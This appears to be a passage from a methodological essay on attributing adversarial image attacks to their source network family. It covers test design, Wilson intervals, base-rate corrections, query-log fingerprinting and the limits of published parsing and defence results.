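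If the spectrum alone predicts architecture as well as the parser does, the parser may still have learned something real about architecture, because stride and pooling should affect the spectrum. The builder would then have a simpler classifier whose evidence people can inspect. But resizing and compression can also affect the spectrum, so this baseline needs the same controls as the parser.

The tests so far assume that every victim belongs to one of the three families, so a parser with three outputs will output one of these families even when none is right. Dotter and colleagues had no "unknown" class and noted that future experiments would benefit from one. Guo and colleagues added a class for clean images that a detector had mistaken for attacks, and still identified the right class for 96.41% of ImageNet images. The added class covers false alarms but not unfamiliar victim models.

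The proposed test uses published vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and relate them to one another through attention. The parser outputs "unknown" whenever its highest probability falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the builder reserves two of the ten training networks in each family and chooses the value at which the parser assigns 95% of their perturbations to a family. The transformers must not influence this choice. The builder then measures how many of the transformers' perturbations the parser wrongly assigns to a family.

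Transformers may be easy to reject because many apply the same weights to each 16-by-16 patch of the image, which could leave a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. DenseNet would be harder, because it is convolutional and has shortcuts like ResNet's. A parser that rejects transformers but classifies every DenseNet as a ResNet has a serious weakness, since an attacker can download either.

### Why networks are the sample

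On the new-seed test, the parser makes 30,000 predictions for each attack, 1,000 for each of 30 networks. All the perturbations from one network depend on the same weights, so if the parser mistakes one ResNet for a VGG, it will probably do so for most of that network's images. A confidence interval that treats the predictions as independent is therefore far too narrow. If 80% of the predictions are right, that 95% interval is about 79.5% to 80.5%.

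A standard formula shows how little the extra images add. With $n$ networks, $m$ images from each, and a correlation $\rho$ between the correctness of two predictions for the same network, the data are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent predictions. If $\rho = 0.5$, then 1,000 images from each of 30 networks are worth about 60 independent predictions, while ten images from each are worth about 55.

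The question is whether the parser will recognise the family of the next network, so the builder should count networks. The parser's most frequent answer across the 1,000 images becomes its verdict for that network. More images make this verdict more stable but do not add another network to the sample. If $k$ of $n$ verdicts are correct and $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, is

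$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With 24 correct verdicts out of 30, the interval for the parser's accuracy is about 63% to 90%, regardless of how many images came from each network. This is clearly better than guessing, which would get 10 right on average and 16 or more only about 2% of the time. But the parser's error rate could still be anywhere from one network in ten to more than one in three. The results for a single family are even less certain, since eight correct verdicts out of ten give an interval of 49% to 94%.

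The builder can train a second parser on the second group of 30 and test it on the first, which gives a somewhat more precise estimate without training more victim models. If the combined score were 48 out of 60, the interval would be about 68% to 88%, although this treats two separate parsers as one. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side of 80% would take about 250 test networks.

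Dotter and colleagues counted an attribution as successful if it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin. With three networks and the 10,000 standard CIFAR-10 test images, an accuracy of 34% would meet that standard if each image counted as an independent trial. Such a result would be evidence only about those three networks, not about others with the same designs.

The right unit to count depends on what has changed. The new-depth test also has 30 test networks in each direction, but they represent only one new design per family. Ten correct verdicts on ten VGG16s are good evidence about VGG16 but much weaker evidence about VGG19. With public weights, several networks from one trainer may share a recipe, so the number of independent trainers matters too.

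The parser that Yao and colleagues designed could be used for a small version of the public-weights test. The GitHub user chenyaofo's collection, *pytorch cifar models*, includes CIFAR-10 weights for ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13, three of the five architectures in their grid. Anyone who has rebuilt the parser with the MSU OPTML Group's code could attack these three models without training another victim. Three wrong answers would be a strong warning, but three correct ones would still leave an interval of 44% to 100% for the parser's accuracy.

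### What each outcome would show

In this table, "high" means well above the one-third expected from guessing, with an interval that excludes it.

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Low on new images | The parser is too simple, the data contain an error, or the traces are too weak to detect at this attack strength. |
| High on new images, near one-third on new seeds | The parser recognises individual networks. It might still learn families from more seeds. |
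| High on new seeds, near one-third on a new depth | The parser recognises particular designs. An investigator would need training data for every design an attacker might use. |
| High on a new depth, near one-third on public weights | The families leave a trace under this recipe, but it does not survive a change of training recipe, training data or preprocessing. |
| High on all four tests | The trace belongs to the family and survives ordinary differences in training, at least for these attacks and with the true perturbation. |
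| Size-only baseline matches the parser | The parser may be using differences in perturbation size, so its accuracy is not evidence of an architectural texture. |
| Spectrum-only baseline matches the parser | The coarseness of the perturbation is enough to explain the accuracy. If the result holds on new seeds and a new depth, stride and pooling are plausible causes. |
| Accuracy on Square matches accuracy on PGD | The data probably contain a clue unrelated to gradients, such as a difference in file handling. |
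| GoogLeNet is classified as ResNet | The parser probably relies on the first layers, not on what the Inception networks have in common. |
| Transformers or DenseNets are assigned to a family with high confidence | The parser can choose among three listed families but cannot tell when the victim belongs to none of them. |

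## Reading a verdict on an attack of unknown origin

Suppose an investigator has ten images that fooled a company's classifier. She doesn't know which algorithm or network the attacker used to compute the perturbations, or whether the parser's training data included anything like that network. The parser will still predict an architecture, so she has to work out how much to trust the prediction.

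### Identifying the attack algorithm

She should start with the attack algorithm, because a parser trained on one attack may be little more accurate than chance on another. If the algorithm is Square, she can probably stop there, since even a parser trained on Square recovers very little about the victim model.

Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, trained a classifier to identify the algorithm, its settings and the victim together. They used FGSM and PGD to attack one pretrained VGG16 and one pretrained ResNet50 with altered ImageNet photographs. Each step changed colour values by 1 or 3 levels, and PGD took 8 or 16 steps. These combinations, plus a class for unaltered photographs, made 13 classes. For broader questions, such as which algorithm the attacker used, they added up the classifier's outputs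 for all classes with the same answer.

The classifier received either the image itself, the image after a Laplacian filter that keeps mainly fine detail, or a set of co-occurrence tables. These tables count how often each pair of colour values occurs in neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a perturbation increases the number of unequal pairs.

| Question | Image | Laplacian filter | Co-occurrence tables |
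|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or unaltered | 92.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Unaltered, FGSM or PGD | 91.9% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| Unaltered, ResNet50 or VGG16 | 92.5% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| All 13 classes | 92.8% | 76.6% | 83.5% |

Goebel and colleagues label these figures as mean average precision in a caption but discuss them as accuracies. The 13-class figures for the image and the co-occurrence tables match the average accuracy per class in their confusion matrices.

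The best input for identifying the algorithm differed from the best one for identifying the victim, so an investigator may need a separate input for each. With co-occurrence tables, the classifier named ResNet50 as the victim in 74.6% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16, although it identified the algorithm and step size correctly. The victim results cover only one network of each design.

Estimates of the number of PGD steps were not useful. The test attacks took 8, 12 or 16 steps, and the best estimates had a root-mean-square error of 3.42 steps. Always answering 12 would give an error of about 3.27 if the three values were equally common.

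In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) included more algorithms but only one victim, a pretrained ResNet50. Their 17 classes were FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ PGD, $\ell_2$ PGD and $\ell_\infty$ Square, each at four limits on perturbation size, plus a patch attack, which can change one region of the image by any amount. A classifier trained on the true perturbations identified the right class 99.4% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing. When they trained it on the altered images instead, its accuracy averaged 54.84% and varied widely between training runs.

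To estimate a perturbation without the clean image, Nicholson and Emanuele compressed the altered image as a JPEG and subtracted the compressed version from the altered image. Compression removes much of the perturbation and some of the photograph's fine detail, so the difference contains both. Accuracy with these estimates was 85.05%. When they added four smaller limits for $\ell_2$ PGD, accuracy fell to 72.11%, while accuracy with the true perturbations was still 97.18%.

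The JPEG method needs no trained estimator, but it should fail on an image that is already a JPEG of the same quality, because compressing it again changes almost nothing. Since every attack targeted the same victim model, the results don't show whether the classifier would recognise PGD on an unfamiliar network. A builder could test this by holding out victim models when training the algorithm classifier too.

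Because the algorithm is uncertain, the investigator shouldn't rely on a single parser. She can weight the parser for each algorithm $a$ by the probability that the attacker used it:

$$P(v \mid x') = \sum_a P(a \mid x') \, P(v \mid x', a),$$

where $v$ is an architecture family. For example, suppose the algorithm is PGD with a probability of 70% and CW with a probability of 30%. If the PGD parser gives Inception 90% and the CW parser gives it 40%, the combined probability is 75%.

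### Inferring more about the attacker

In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) try to recover the model an attacker used to plan the attack, the changes the attacker can make to the data, and the attacker's objective. The attacker's model is called the victim model in model parsing. SHERLOC searches for the values of these three properties that make the optimal attacks as close as possible to the observed ones. It needs the clean inputs and assumes that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem.

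Choi and colleagues tested linear regression, logistic regression and polynomial classifiers on synthetic data and three small real datasets, with 8 to 30 features per example. They did not test deep image networks, so we cannot use their scores to predict how well anyone could identify a ResNet.

Their main theoretical result proves that, for linear models, an observer who fixes any two of the three properties can always find a value of the third that makes the observed attack optimal. The same attack could therefore come from different victim models if the attackers had different objectives. A parser avoids some of this ambiguity by assuming a short list of architectures and familiar attack algorithms, but its prediction then depends on those assumptions.

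In the experiments on linear models, SHERLOC often reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly while recovering little about the attacker. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it recovered almost nothing about the attacker's model, but a defence based on its estimate still achieved 95% to 97% of the improvement available with full knowledge of the attacker.

### Query logs

If the company logs the images submitted to its classifier, the log may be more informative than the final adversarial example. A query attack usually leaves hundreds or thousands of similar submissions. If such a sequence leads up to the adversarial example, the victim model is probably the company's own network, and the investigator doesn't need a parser. Otherwise, the attacker more likely computed the perturbation elsewhere. An attacker can also combine the two methods by starting with a perturbation from another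 network and refining it with queries.

*SEA* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2023) describes a system that recognises attacks from their queries. The system collects logged images that resemble the adversarial example and examines the change from each query to the next. It models the sequence with a hidden Markov model, in which the attack switches between procedures that the observer can't see directly, such as estimating a gradient or searching along a line. Each procedure tends to produce a particular kind of change. An attack's fingerprint is a small matrix of the probabilities of switching from one procedure to another.

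Gao and colleagues studied 11 attack variants. After a single recorded incident, SEA recognised the next incident of the same attack more than 90% of the time and ranked the right attack among its top three candidates more than 95% of the time. Image-based classifiers usually need thousands of examples of an attack. On text classifiers, whose attacks resemble one another more closely, SEA was right over 70% of the time.

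Logs can also contain signs of particular software. Gao and colleagues found that more than half the queries from two attacks in version 1.14 of the ART library were duplicates. A pattern like this could be more useful for linking incidents than knowing that the attacker used a ResNet. However, SEA does not identify the attacker, and it can miss part of the attack sequence because some attacks begin with random noise, which has no visible connection to the final image.

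### Base rates

SEA chooses the attack under which the observed queries are most probable. This rule is best if all attacks are equally common, as Gao and colleagues assume. The same assumption is doubtful for victim models, since attackers probably use some networks much more often than others.

Suppose a parser predicts Inception for 90% of perturbations computed on Inception networks and for 5% of those computed on other networks. If one attack in ten was computed on an Inception network, then among 1,000 attacks the parser will predict Inception correctly 90 times and wrongly 45 times. A prediction of Inception is therefore right about 67% of the time.

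The same calculation is simpler with odds:

$$\text{odds after the prediction} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 18. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. If one attack in three came from Inception, the prediction would be right 90% of the time. If only one in 100 did, it would be right about 15% of the time. Download counts, earlier cases and the default networks in attack software can give the investigator a rough idea of the base rate. If these disagree, she can report the likelihood ratio with a range of probabilities.

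The 90% and 5% must come from a test on networks held out of the parser's training. If the parser predicted Inception for only 60% of attacks from new Inception networks and for 15% of attacks from other new networks, the likelihood ratio would be 4. With the same base rate of one in ten, an Inception prediction would be right 31% of the time.

A parser's output probabilities need a similar correction because they reflect how common each family was in its training data. Suppose a parser trained on equal numbers of attacks from each family gives an image these probabilities.

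| Family | Parser's output | Base rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 80% | 10% | 43% |
| ResNet | 15% | 60% | 49% |
| VGG | 5% | 30% | 8% |

To correct the outputs, the investigator multiplies each one by the base rate of its architecture and rescales the results to add up to 100%. ResNet is now slightly more likely than Inception. The correction works only if the outputs are well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time on new networks.

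### Combining several images

Ten images seem to offer much stronger evidence than one. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of Inception and the images were independent, the combined ratio would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Odds of 1 to 9 would become about 114 to 1, a probability of 99%.

Pooling reduces errors caused by individual photographs, but not errors caused by the network itself, which will probably recur on all ten images.

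Suppose one in 20 non-Inception networks produces perturbations that the parser can't distinguish from Inception's. Then, for any number of images, the evidence is at least 5% as probable if the victim is a non-Inception network as it is if the victim is Inception, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20. If the prior odds of Inception are 1 to 9, its probability can't rise above 69%.

Choi and colleagues found a comparable limit in a much simpler setting. On a polynomial classifier with 12 features, SHERLOC's recovery score for the attacker's model was 0.46 to 0.48 with 100 observed attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 with 5,000. A score of 0 means the result is no better than the starting guess, and 1 means it is as good as knowing the model.

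Measuring the likelihood ratio for whole batches is safer. The builder takes networks absent from the parser's training data, draws ten images from each, and records how often the combined prediction is Inception. The new-seed test proposed earlier has 20 such networks from the ResNet and VGG families. Even if the parser got all 20 right, the true rate of false Inception predictions could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The investigator could safely claim a likelihood ratio of only about 7, even if the parser also recognised every Inception network. With a base rate of one in ten, this gives a 44% probability that the victim is an Inception network.

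Pooling also assumes that all ten images were made using the same victim model. If the attacker used a ResNet for five and a VGG for the other five, a combined prediction of either family would be wrong for half the images. The investigator should examine the individual predictions and any other evidence that links the images before pooling.

### When the listed answers are wrong

The examples so far assume that the parser's error rates apply to every victim the attacker might have used. Suppose instead that 10% of attacks come from Inception, 60% from the other families on the parser's list, and 30% from unlisted designs such as transformers. If the parser predicts Inception for 40% of attacks from unlisted designs, the probability that an Inception prediction is right falls from 67% to

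$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.40} = 37.5\%.$$

The "unknown" threshold proposed earlier should prevent some of these errors. For unknown attack algorithms, Nicholson and Emanuele suggest starting with an entropic loss, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when an example belongs to none of them. They did not test this, but a builder could apply the same idea to unknown victims. The training examples should come from several unlisted designs, and the test examples from different unlisted designs.

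**Attacks on several models.** An attacker can compute a perturbation on several networks together, for instance by following a weighted sum of their gradients:

$$\sum_k w_k \nabla_x L_k.$$

Such an attack has several victim models, so a parser that must choose one family can give only part of the answer. Each network can still leave traces, though. If two networks have independent, normally distributed gradients of equal size, the sign of the sum matches the sign of each network's gradient at 75% of values. With four networks, it matches at 67%, compared with 50% for an unrelated network. If one network's gradient is much larger than the others, its traces will dominate.

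A parser for attacks on combinations of networks could have a separate yes-or-no output for each architecture family, so that it could report both ResNet and VGG. Its training data would have to include such attacks, and the test should use combinations absent from the training data.

An attacker who expects the investigator to use a parser may try to hide the traces or imitate those of another family. Yao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and DMI-FGSM reduced accuracy only slightly. But these algorithms are designed to fool other classifiers, not to mislead a parser, so these results are weak evidence about deliberate disguise. Nicholson and Emanuele also did not test attacks designed to evade their method.

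Gao and colleagues argue that investigators have an advantage over defenders. A defence has to work when the attack arrives, but an investigator can keep improving the analysis afterwards, when the attacker can no longer change the trace. This is a good reason to keep the original image files and logs. But a better parser can't recover traces of the network that the attacker removed before submitting the image.

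An attacker may not need a disguise at all, since identifying a popular ResNet hardly narrows the list of suspects.

### Using the verdict for defence

Yao and colleagues propose using the source network's attributes to defend against transfer attacks. The defender replaces the target with a model whose kernel size, activation function or sparsity differs from the source's. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet9 networks and $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

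| Attributes changed | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.7% |
| Sparsity | 10.9% | 90.6% |
| Kernel size | 31.2% | 90.4% |
| Activation function | 50.1% | 91.7% |
| Kernel size and sparsity | 34.6% | 90.1% |
| Activation function and sparsity | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Kernel size and activation function | 63.3% | 91.1% |
| All three | 66.3% | 91.2% |

Changing the activation function helped more than any other single change, and accuracy on clean images hardly varied. Even with all three attributes changed, the attack lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

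Yao and colleagues do not state which network they used for the 0% baseline, but they probably attacked each network with perturbations computed on that same network. The collection seems to contain only one ResNet9 for each combination of attributes, so a target with unchanged attributes would be the source itself. The clean accuracy of 90.7% also matches the average for all 27 ResNet9 networks.

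If this reading is right, the baseline is a direct attack, while the other rows are transfer attacks on networks that differ from the source in both weights and attributes. The missing control is a ResNet9 with the same attributes as the source, trained from a new seed. If its accuracy under attack were 30%, changing the kernel size would add only about one percentage point, and changing the activation function about 20. If its accuracy were close to zero, the changed attributes would account for nearly all of the improvement. The sparsity row can't replace this control, because the dense and sparse networks may have inherited many of the same weights.

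The choice of replacement may also have affected the results. If Yao and colleagues had averaged over every possible replacement, each network would have served as a replacement equally often, so clean accuracy would be 90.7% in every row. It ranges from 90.1% to 91.8%, so they seem to have favoured some replacements. If they picked the most robust one each time, they would have had two candidates when changing one attribute, four when changing two and eight when changing three. Some of the improvement from changing more attributes could then come from having more candidates to choose from.

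The experiment also appears to assume that the defender knows the source's attributes. A real defender would have to infer them with a parser. If the parser got the activation function wrong, the defender might choose a replacement with the same activation function as the source. Yao and colleagues could measure the parser's contribution by comparing three defences: one that knows the source's attributes, one that uses the parser's predictions, and one that picks a replacement at random.
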